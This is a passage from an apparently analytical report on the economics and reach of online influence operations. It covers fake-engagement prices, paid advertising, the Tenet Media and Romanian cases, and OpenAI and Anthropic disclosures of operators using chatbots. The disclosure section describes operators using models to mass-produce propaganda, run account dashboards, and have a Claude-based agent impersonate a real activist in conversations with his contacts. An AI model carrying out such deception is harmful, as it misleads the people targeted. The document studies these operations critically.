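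The 2025 round was larger. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement from ten providers. In response, 30,011 accounts produced over 100,000 units of fake engagement, including 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views.

How much they paid is less clear. The report gives €252 as the cost of both this engagement and a separate test of advertising. The advertising test cost €130 for the campaigns and €121 for fake comments on them, €251 in total, so the €252 almost certainly belongs there. A better estimate for the fake engagement is about $230, the total of ten cryptocurrency transfers to the providers described in a section on payments, although these may also have covered the comments on the advertisements.

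None of this bought reach directly, because the likes and comments came from fake accounts. Paid engagement can still help if a platform's software counts it as a sign of popularity and recommends the post, or if readers trust a post more because others seem to like it. The simulations of flooding covered earlier assume such an effect. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured how quickly the engagement arrived and how much of it the platforms removed, but not whether it brought any real viewers.

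Delivery was slower in 2025, when 76.5% of the engagement arrived within 72 hours, compared with about 96% in 2024. The platforms also removed more of the fake accounts, deleting an average of 50.4% within five weeks in 2025. The same report gives 13% for 2024, although the 2024 report gave 15%.

The 50.4% average weights the seven platforms equally, but their removal rates varied widely. VKontakte, the Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts, up from 2%. The other six averaged about 43%. Bluesky, which removed 55%, was not part of the 2024 test.

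| Platform | Price of one fake account | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | €0.01 | 84% |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | €0.07 | 43% |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | €0.15 | 56% |
| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | €0.08 | 68% |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | €0.14 | 79% |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | €0.26 | 100% |
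| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | €17.88 | 70% |

The last column shows that removing an account often leaves its likes and comments in place. Even on VKontakte, where nearly all the accounts that produced the engagement were removed, 70% of it remained. TikTok's figure is uncertain, because the report gives 68% in one place and 83% in another.

### What an account costs to keep

An account's effective price is its purchase price divided by its chance of survival. X accounts are almost as cheap to buy as Instagram accounts, but they cost about the same as TikTok accounts after adjusting for removals. The removal rates come from accounts that vendors use to deliver engagement in bulk, and a carefully run persona may last longer. However, the researchers published their posts from four accounts on each platform, and Bluesky removed all four and X removed two.

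Even the effective prices are only cents on most platforms, because they leave out the work that goes into an account. If X removes accounts at a steady rate that matches the loss of 82% in five weeks, an operator who wants to keep 1,000 accounts live for a year has to buy about 18,000 replacements. At 1.3 cents each, they cost around €230. If a worker paid $4 an hour spends half an hour giving each one a profile and some history, the labour costs about $36,000. On TikTok, with 4% removed in five weeks, the operator buys about 420 replacements and spends about $850 on labour.

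AI can reduce this expense. If it cut the half-hour to three minutes, the labour on X would cost about $3,600. This saving is in distribution costs, and it grows with the number of accounts the platform removes. But AI would not replace the followers lost with each account.

Engagement vendors seem to run modest businesses. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced a Russian provider's payment address, which had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months, or around $390 per payment. An address used by a British provider had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments, or around $95 each. The Russian provider's income was very high in 2024, when many countries held elections, and then fell. These sums are minimums, since the researchers could trace only four of their ten payments and a provider can use any number of addresses. The fake accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and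 commercial products, with a growing minority of political and military content.

The NATO experiment and the Cambridge index both find that fake accounts are cheap, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. The company Trementum, or its research arm, helped build both, and the NATO report takes its prices for text-message verification from the index.

### Advertisements

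Advertising reaches people who have never followed the operator, because the platform puts the content in their feeds. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested advertising with purchased accounts that were ready to run advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and with an ordinary fake account on X. For €130, their AI-generated posts received 206,234 views and 200 likes.

That is 63 euro cents, or about 73 US cents, per thousand views. On X, €10 bought 156,000 fake views, or about 6 euro cents per thousand, so a view from an advertisement cost roughly ten times as much as one from a bot. The €130 may not include the price of the accounts, which cost several times more than ordinary fake ones.

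The views may represent far fewer than 206,234 people, and few of them may have paid attention. Platforms often show one person the same advertisement several times, and many count a view after a very short time on screen. Only about one view in a thousand produced a like. The researchers relied on the platforms' own counts and assumed that the views were organic, so they could not rule out automated ones. The posts were non-political and did not try to change anyone's beliefs. The price does show how cheaply an operator with a bought account can get a post displayed. The section on changing minds discusses what a view is worth.

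The researchers then spent €121 on fake comments for the same advertisements and received 17,442. After 72 hours, Instagram had 340% of the comments they had ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. The total is close to the 17,553 comments in the main experiment, so the report may have counted some comments twice.

The advertisements that real operators bought were more expensive. The Internet Research Agency's Facebook advertisements cost $8.77 per thousand people reached. Because that price is per person and one person may have seen several advertisements, the gap in price per view is smaller than it looks.

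### Doppelganger's clicks

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that copies the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* and fills the copies with invented articles. Two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, have run it since 2022. Few people would find these websites on their own or through Facebook's recommendations, so Doppelganger bought advertisements.

When Meta first exposed the network in September 2022, it reported that the network had spent about $105,000 on advertisements and that its Facebook Pages had about 4,000 followers. The research groups Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics later counted more than 8,000 political advertisements that Meta had run for the Social Design Agency between August 2023 and October 2024, after the European Union had sanctioned the company. They estimated that these advertisements cost $338,000 and drew about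 123,000 clicks.

This works out to $42 per advertisement and $2.75 per click. A click is better evidence of attention than a view, but it does not show that the person read the article, and some clicks are accidental or come from people investigating the campaign. At 40 cents for a human-written post, the text of each advertisement would have cost about 1% of what the operator paid to show it. The fake article behind the link costs more to write, but the operator can use it for many advertisements.

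Documents leaked from the Social Design Agency in September 2024 contain much larger numbers. The company counted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, according to the European news outlets that obtained the files. At Cyber Front Z's rate of 6 to 14 cents per comment, paying people to write them would have cost $2.0 million to $4.7 million. Software may have posted most of them, or the company may have inflated the count.

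The leaked documents were internal, but the company still had a motive to inflate its figures for output and reach, because it was reporting to the officials who paid for its work. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the leak and concluded that the company exaggerated the campaign's effect and presented Western exposés of it as proof of success. The company's figures are therefore less reliable than the advertising records, which come from the platform that collected the money.

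### Paying people who have an audience

The best-documented purchase of influencers involves Tenet Media, an online video company in Tennessee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) charges two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly funding and directing the company, which it calls "U.S. Company-1". CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identifies it as Tenet Media from Tennessee records that show the same incorporation date as the indictment.

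RT's employees concealed their role by using an invented Belgian-French financier named Eduard Grigoriann. Early in 2023, a persona who claimed to work for Grigoriann sent one of Tenet's founders a shortlist of commentators and offered $1 million to $2 million a year for the right one. The founder replied that one commentator wanted closer to $5 million a year and another wanted $100,000 per weekly episode. The founder warned that advertising income could not cover such fees, but the personas went ahead.

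The first commentator, who had over 2.4 million YouTube subscribers, agreed to make four videos a week for $400,000 a month, plus a $100,000 signing bonus and a performance bonus. That is about $23,000 per video before bonuses. The second, with over 1.3 million subscribers, got $100,000 per video. If every subscriber had watched every video, the first commentator's videos would have cost about $10 per thousand viewers and the second's about $77.

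Between October 2023 and August 2024, Tenet received about $9.7 million from foreign shell companies, nearly 90% of everything paid into its account. About $8.7 million went to the production companies of three commentators. Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. The $9.7 million works out to about $606 per thousand views.

This figure is a ceiling, because Tenet also published on TikTok, Instagram, X, Facebook and Rumble, and the indictment doesn't include view counts for those platforms. If they had ten times as many views as YouTube in total, the price would fall to about $55 per thousand, still 75 times the price in the NATO advertising test. Counting only views of messages that RT wrote would raise the price, because many of the views went to videos in which commentators gave their own opinions, though prosecutors say the subjects often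 suited Russia.

RT had hoped to use the commentators' existing audiences, but the contracts did not require the commentators to share Tenet's videos with their own followers. In February 2024 one of the RT employees, posing as an editor, complained to a founder that "we are falling behind with numbers". She then introduced a second persona, supposedly from the investor's team, to repeat the request for daily sharing. Tenet had paid for well-known commentators, but many of their viewers stayed on the original channels.

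The operation's own content was a minor expense. From January to June 2024 the same RT employee supplied links to about 841 short clips, and Tenet's staff routinely posted them. AI could now make or edit many such clips for very little money. But the three commentators received about 90% of the foreign money, so cutting every other expense, including the founders' fees, would have saved at most about 10%. An AI-generated presenter could replace a commentator's face and voice, but it would start without the 2.4 million people who had already subscribed.

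An indictment contains allegations, and prosecutors select evidence to prove a crime. Here they had to show that the defendants conspired to make Tenet act as an unregistered foreign agent and to launder money. Payments matter much more to that case than audience size, so the indictment documents them closely but gives only one round figure for views, with no breakdown by commentator and nothing on how long people watched. Court files also overrepresent expensive operations, because bank transfers leave evidence that small cash payments usually don't.

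### Payments on TikTok in Romania

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. He declared no campaign spending. According to intelligence documents that the Romanian president declassified on 4 December, one TikTok account paid $381,000 within a month to users who had promoted Georgescu. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

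The same $381,000 would have paid for about 3.2 million AI-drafted and reviewed posts. Whoever spent it instead paid people with followers, who could promote the candidate to Romanians immediately. The documents do not link the payments to views of particular videos, so they give no cost per view.

Unpaid supporters also did much of the promotion. *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), from the DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a Telegram channel that opened on 15 June, five months before the vote. It offered supporters edited videos and step-by-step instructions for spreading them on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The volunteers had real contacts, and recruiting them took only the effort of running the channel. Dividing the payments by all the views of Georgescu's videos would therefore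 make the paid promotion look cheaper than it was.

Who paid for what is also uncertain. The Romanian news outlet Snoop reported in December 2024, citing findings by the tax authority, that the National Liberal Party had funded an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The declassified documents had treated that campaign as part of a suspicious pattern. Outsiders could not have learned of the party's funding from the documents alone, because intelligence services publish a summary of their conclusions and withhold most of the evidence.

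Fake engagement makes it hard to estimate the price of a view from TikTok's public figures. The Romanian organisation Expert Forum (2026) analysed 23,599 viral political videos from the first months of 2026. Those it monitored between 1 April and 11 May drew 101.9 million views, 829,000 shares and 68,400 comments, and 52% of the comments belonged to clusters of duplicates. The accounts behind the videos had 267,799 followers, of whom 53.1% had never posted a video. Many real people only watch, so an empty account is not necessarily fake. But if a large part of the followers and comments are artificial, some of the views probably are too, and any price per view calculated from the total would be too low.

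### When content is the larger cost

At an advertising price of 73 cents per thousand views, the 40 cents that a human-written post costs would buy about 550 views. The 12 cents for a reviewed AI post would buy about 160, and the price of an unreviewed post from GPT-6.2 Astra would buy two. Once a post has an audience of several thousand, the operator spends nearly everything on distribution, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

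The table shows how much an operator saves on the combined cost of writing and advertising a post by replacing a human writer with AI and a reviewer. It uses the price per thousand views in the NATO test and the price the Internet Research Agency paid per thousand people reached.

| Audience for each post | Saving at $0.73 per thousand | Saving at $8.77 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 22% |
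| 1,000 | 25% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 0.3% |

AI hardly changes the cost of a single advertisement aimed at a large audience. It greatly reduces the cost for an operator who wants a different message for every hundred people, because writing each message without AI costs more than showing it, at least at the lower price for views. Cheap content therefore makes narrow targeting affordable, as Goldstein and colleagues expected, although the operator still pays for every view.

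Video has also become cheaper to make. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 paid for thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of short videos, and their software produced and published posts on all seven platforms without human help. A video that costs a few cents is worth making for an audience of a hundred, which would never have justified hiring a camera crew. At the average advertising price in their test, €10 bought about 16,000 views.

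## What AI companies report about operations they disrupted

AI developers' disclosure reports show what some operators did with a language model and, less completely, how many people saw the result. A disclosure report is a published description of an operation that a company or researcher detected, often accompanied by a takedown of the accounts involved. OpenAI published its first in May 2024 and had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic described nine cases in September 2026.

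### What a developer can see

An AI company can examine what its customers type and what the model returns, so it can see an operator's plans, instructions and drafts before anyone publishes them. Social media companies, by contrast, usually find an operation after its posts are circulating. Operators also ask chatbots to edit internal documents, which can reveal their employers, their tactics and the successes they claim.

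OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations". The reports suggested an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and AI models running on the operators' own machines. The user had also asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the progress reports suggested the campaign went ahead without it.

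AI developers' investigators can't directly see what happens to content once it leaves their service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that they then depend on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. One method is to search the web for text the model wrote. Anthropic's investigators found one exact copy of a Telegram post that Claude had written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, with about 2,000 views. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti ran similar headlines, and other pro-Kremlin outlets republished its article. Searching for exact copies misses such variants, so it tends to understate how far the content spread.

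People outside OpenAI can see a post but can't tell whether AI wrote it. When OpenAI's first report came out, Naushad UzZaman of the security firm Blackbird.AI said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that no reliable detector existed.

Developers can't always recognise abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website, that could come from an ordinary customer or from someone running an influence operation. Much of the help that makes these operations cheaper falls into this zone.

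### Output and audience in Anthropic's cases

Anthropic disrupted its nine operations between December 2025 and August 2026. It rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Output or accounts | Spread that Anthropic found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets praising a minister | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| French advertising agency | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites | Little engagement from real people | Two |
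| Istanbul technology company, aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts, a fake news site, invented dossiers | No breakout | Two |
| Network linked to an Iranian opposition movement in exile | Fake spokespeople, Instagram accounts, impersonated conversations | The movement's own media and supporting accounts | Two |
| One operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels, with no sign of a wider audience | Three |
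| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts, a copied human rights group | Several platforms, with no confirmed wider attention | Three |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in several languages | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily radio scripts, posts, forged documents | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
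| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions, voice-over scripts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not rated |

The French agency's network produced the most text but found few readers. Its software rewrote real news with a political slant for each country, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Each site carried an average of about 127 articles, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. But the agency registered the sites in mid-2025 and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the sites probably had several months to attract readers.

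Only 318 of the articles, under 4%, were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Anthropic saw signs of paying customers. Many of the others may have been meant to make the sites look like newsrooms, as DC Weekly's rewritten articles were. Anthropic found that the articles were intended to raise the sites' search rankings, which would have brought in readers without social media.

The Bangladeshi case shows how little labour it now takes to produce false news in volume. Each run of the operator's program requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts from Claude, so about a hundred runs would account for the recorded output. Other software turned the text into audio and video, and a script could schedule uploads a month ahead. The stories favoured the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and targeted its rural supporters with limited literacy. Written posts would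 have reached few of these people, so cheap video widened the operator's possible audience.

In Malaysia, a company used Claude to help build dashboards for running fake accounts and setting how many artificial views each politician should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. In the NATO experiment, a million fake views on X cost about €64 and a thousand fake accounts cost €13, so the company was probably selling mainly its software, which combined the accounts with voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, and some of those views were probably fake.

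Some of Anthropic's ratings look too high. On Nimmo's scale, an operation on several platforms without breakout is Category Two. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi and Emirati campaigns in Category Three because they were active on several platforms, though it found no wider audience for either. The Iranian institutions' content appeared on outside channels, but one of the three operations paid for promotion on more than 100 of them. If all three cases were rated one category lower, only the radio operation would remain above Category Two.

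The scale also fits the Emirati campaign poorly, because it sought a small and powerful audience. Its operator profiled members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its description of the case, it says it can't confirm this.

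Russian state media had no such difficulty finding an audience. Staff and contractors used Claude to turn news, polling data and ministry statements into finished copy, which the outlets published or broadcast. At least one item aired. The outlets had already paid for editors and channels and had regular viewers, so cheaper content was useful to them immediately. It may not have enlarged their audience, because airtime is limited and a new script replaces an old one. Anthropic can't tell how much of the outlets' output Claude helped produce.

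The Central African operation also already had a way to distribute its content. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the radio station Lengo Songo in 2017, years before the station's operator could have used Claude. Since the station belonged to the operation, the Category Four rating depends largely on the local news outlets that carried the same content. Anthropic concludes that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no real engagement, and that the largest real audiences came through state media.

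### OpenAI's findings from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's first report covered five operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the operators had used OpenAI's models to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies, draw cartoons and debug code. OpenAI's *Threat Intel Report* (2024) found no meaningful increase in their audiences from using the models, and rated none of the operations above Category Two. OpenAI nicknamed an Israeli company's campaign "Zero Zeno", partly because so few people engaged with it.

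| Report | Operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from four countries | None above Two |
| June 2026 | Chinese comments and cartoons about data centres and tariffs | One |
| August 2026 | Russian campaign promoting a fake research institute | Lower end of Three |
| October 2026 | Iranian social media comments | Two |
| October 2026 | Articles by invented journalists, from the same Iranian operators | Four |
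| October 2026 | Russian operation with a fake research centre in Latin America | Five |

The cases in the table differ too much to show that AI has steadily extended the reach of these operations. They are also only a third of the 30 operations that OpenAI has exposed.

The February 2026 report, which is not in the table, includes a comparison that helps separate the effect of content from that of distribution. Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. Some of these posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts was probably one of the main reasons for the difference. The operator, model and time of writing were the same, but the comparison is weaker than an experiment because the operators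 chose which account posted which comment, and some of the views may be fake.

The same report found a similar pattern in a romance scam run from Cambodia. The scammers wrote advertisements with ChatGPT for a fake dating agency and paid social media companies to show them to Indonesian men. Those targeted advertisements seem to have been a key source of engagement.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that posed as Americans or posted through fake accounts on X. One blamed data centres for rising electricity prices and linked to real news stories. The other criticised American tariffs, and its accounts on X interacted with others that falsely claimed hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement. OpenAI gives a Category One rating,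 which is for activity on a single platform, but also says the data-centre group's posts appeared on several. That would normally make a campaign Category Two.

The International Burke Institute, a fake institute, described itself as an expert community in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the site also listed at least three of the think tank's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

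Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's website. Few people saw the typical post. Telegram channels connected with the operation did better, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though OpenAI doesn't say how the channels gained those followers. AI saved little on the articles because copying them was already nearly free.

### The hoax that reached a European politician

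OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, includes the first operation the company has rated Category Five. Russian operators appear to have controlled a Social Research Center in Latin America through a persona named Mia Clark. The centre hired local people to do research, apparently without telling them who ran it, and much of what it published was their own work. The wider operation tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

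*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators also used the chatbot to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fabrications spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. A denial is good evidence that officials had noticed a claim, but it can also bring the claim to people who would otherwise have missed it.

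The Category Five rating comes from another hoax. In their internal reports, the operators said they had emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had covered one such event. A Polish report on it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

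The news reports and the politician's response are public, but the claim that the email led to the school event comes from the operators. OpenAI warns that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. If their account is true, the hoax spread because a school held a real event and journalists found it newsworthy. A short email like this one took little effort to write even before AI.

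### Outlets that already had readers

In the Iranian case in the October report, the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four, although officials and readers at larger news organisations may never have seen them. It rated the same operators' social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies, Category Two.

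The articles appeared in outlets that already had readers, while the comments had to find their own audience. Antoniuk notes that one of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Far fewer people probably read any one article, because Facebook now seldom shows posts that link to outside websites. Not every article needed an editor's approval. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site where anyone can register and post without prior review by staff.

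Paying an outlet can achieve the same thing. In an earlier operation that OpenAI called "Sponsored Discontent", probable Chinese operators used ChatGPT to produce articles that news websites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published, often on the same day. One article was labeled "sponsored", and an operator asked the model to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news outlet. OpenAI thinks some of the articles may have been paid for.

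Bot Mutiny reports that, across its 30 cases, OpenAI finds that operations that place content in real media tend to reach further than those using fake social media accounts. Anthropic's finding about state media fits this pattern. The Burke Institute's Telegram channels are a partial exception, since they gathered followers under invented names, but that operation only just reached Category Three.

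The highest-rated cases from the two companies may also involve the same organisation. Anthropic linked the Central African operator to Politology, a Russian group that grew out of Wagner's influence work. OpenAI found evidence suggesting that the Latin American operation was connected to Politology too. Politology's predecessors belonged to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who backed the Internet Research Agency. In 2020 people linked to the Agency set up a fake independent news outlet, which OpenAI compares with the Social Research Center. The group's record goes back well before ChatGPT, so experience and local staff are more likely than AI to explain its reach.

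AI may still have helped the Iranian operators get past editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the language seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled more with this a few years ago. If so, AI made the articles easier to place as well as cheaper to produce. How much easier is unclear, because OpenAI's figures count published articles but not rejected pitches. An operator who succeeds once in five pitches gains much less from cheap drafts than one who succeeds once in five hundred.

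### Work other than writing

Operators also used AI to manage accounts, choose targets, talk to people and write reports for their superiors. Some of this work is part of distribution, so AI could make distribution cheaper even where it does not make posts more popular.

Looking after accounts is the most direct example. The Chinese group that wrote about data centres asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. One of its work reports discussed how to give accounts believable daily lives and keep them active long-term. The Malaysian platform put new accounts through a period of ordinary activity before using them in campaigns. In the previous section's example, similar work cost $36,000 a year in labour for 1,000 accounts on X. Software could remove much of that expense, but not the risk that X deletes the accounts.

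Operators also used AI to do their audience research. The network linked to the Iranian opposition collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history, which would let it write for small groups. Cheap content makes this kind of narrow targeting affordable, but the operators still had to find a way to reach each group.

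The same network used AI to impersonate a real activist. Operators told a Claude-based agent to study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Impersonating a friend gives operators strong ties from the start, which a newly invented persona lacks. Reach was small, though. In one case the accounts sent a fabricated headline to just over 30 contacts at once.

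Much of the remaining work was administrative. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts requiring political loyalty, score journalists' articles and recommend which staff to dismiss. The Iranian institutions used it to write doctrine manuals and build databases of targets, work that Anthropic says would otherwise need a fully staffed office. Anthropic did not measure how many people the AI replaced, and the larger operations still employed many. One of the Iranian operations used dozens of activists to repackage material, and the opposition network had a committee that approved content.

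Staff in the Latin American operation used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. This saved them time but brought the campaign no readers. Easily produced reports can even make a campaign less efficient if staff use them to exaggerate its results, because the people paying for it then know less about what works.

Using a developer's chatbot for this work can also set an operation back. Musser's estimate that getting caught wastes up to two hours of staff time may be about right when the company only closes an account. The Bangladeshi operator went through 29 Claude accounts, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier, in October 2024. The loss can be larger when an investigation uncovers the rest of a campaign. OpenAI started with social media posts and ended up exposing the Burke Institute's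 website, index and Telegram channels.

An operator who saves 28 cents a post, as in the worked example from the section on production, saves $2,800 on 10,000 posts. If exposure would destroy a front organisation that cost $100,000 to build, a 3% chance of exposure is enough to cancel that saving. Operators with valuable assets therefore have a good reason to run open models on their own machines.

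### Weighing the companies' evidence

That incentive probably distorts the record. Careful operators who use their own models never appear in it, and those who do may be less competent than average. The Chinese progress reports describe a strategy built around locally run models, so OpenAI saw a large campaign's paperwork but little of its content. Operators also move between companies. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator's account after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. The Bangladeshi operator's image prompts presumably went to another company's model, since Claude did not generate images.

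The published cases also aren't a random sample of those the companies caught. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to estimate what share of AI-assisted operations fail. When a company stops an operation while the operator is still preparing it, a low rating is also weak evidence of the audience it might have reached. This matters most for lone operators such as the Kenyan, who was preparing for an election in 2027, and less for the French network, which had already published thousands of articles.

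The companies also have a commercial interest in how their products appear. Reporting that they caught an operation early and that it had little effect reassures customers and regulators, while reporting sophisticated misuse makes the product look powerful. OpenAI had a more specific conflict of interest in its June report, because the operators criticised data centres and made false claims about OpenAI itself. The company calls data centres a foundation of American technological leadership and presents the campaign as an attack on it. But OpenAI acknowledges that the campaign exploited real concerns about energy prices, and says it found no evidence of meaningful breakout.

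Renée DiResta's October 2026 Lawfare article, published three days before OpenAI's false-front report, opens with two of Anthropic's cases. In one, Iranian propagandists used Claude to draft doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. In the other, a former Sputnik Moldova editor used it to produce articles. Both cases show the gains in output that DiResta accepts, but neither includes data on readers' opinions, and she leaves open whether such content changes them. The Russian case in OpenAI's report doesn't settle that question either, because OpenAI traced news coverage and a politician's reaction but didn't survey anyone in Peru or Poland.

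Outsiders have checked some of the companies' claims. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation and independently confirmed the identities of those involved. NPR found the Peruvian and Polish news reports and contacted outlets that had published articles under the invented journalists' names. Middle East Monitor, a British site that had published at least 21 articles under four of those names, has since removed their author pages.

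## What platforms and outside investigators have found

Unlike an AI developer, a social media company can see when an account opened, where its operator logged in, who followed it and how often its posts were shown to users. Companies publish only a small part of this data. Outside investigators work from public posts, data that platforms share and any data they manage to save before a takedown.

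### Accounts that attacked data centres

On 27 August 2026 X announced that its safety team had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy. They wrote that AI strains the electricity grid and raises prices, and shared cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich at the public's expense. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* put their audience at thousands of followers.

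Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked whether the Chinese data centre bots that X suspended had reached an audience. X had published screenshots but no account names, so he took an obscure hashtag from the screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson database that keeps data from suspended accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Most linked to news stories, several of them about an electricity auction. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had no engagement. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts and called the affair a "non-story".

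His search found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and only those that had used one hashtag. The search also can't show that Americans would have ignored the campaign if it had lasted, because accounts that disappear after two or three posts have no time to collect followers, whatever they write. In this case the operator's bottleneck was keeping accounts online, and cheaper cartoons would not have helped with that.

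X's announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September, so exposure brought the campaign far more attention than its own posts had. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta complains that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000 and using them to dismiss real opposition to data centres. She notes that X did not disclose how much engagement the 200 accounts received, what the other 199,800 did, or whether the 200 formed a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. OpenAI had exposed what looks like part of the same network in June and traced it to a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. X and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the argument over data centres, which is a good reason for outsiders to check X's account of the network.

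### Views on YouTube

Google calls the largest Chinese network DRAGONBRIDGE, and others call it Spamouflage Dragon. In 2023 Google disabled more than 57,000 of the network's YouTube channels and over 900,000 videos, or about 16 videos per channel. *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) reports that 80% of the channels had no subscribers. About 30% of the videos had no views, and over 65% had fewer than 100.

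These percentages are weaker evidence of failure than they look. Views are so uneven that most posts in even a successful mass campaign would get few of them. In the earlier example of a million posts that together draw 30 million views, about 97% of the posts get fewer than 100. Roughly 300,000 DRAGONBRIDGE videos reached 100 views, and Google has not published the total views or the view counts of the most popular videos. Butler's other finding is stronger evidence of failure. Google can see which accounts interact with a video, and where DRAGONBRIDGE's content drew any engagement, nearly all of it came from the network's own accounts.

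The share of DRAGONBRIDGE videos with at least 100 views may have grown. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* reported that over 80% of that year's videos had fewer than 100 views. The figure for 2023 was over 65%. If the network's own accounts supplied the additional views, the change means only that it was inflating its view counts more.

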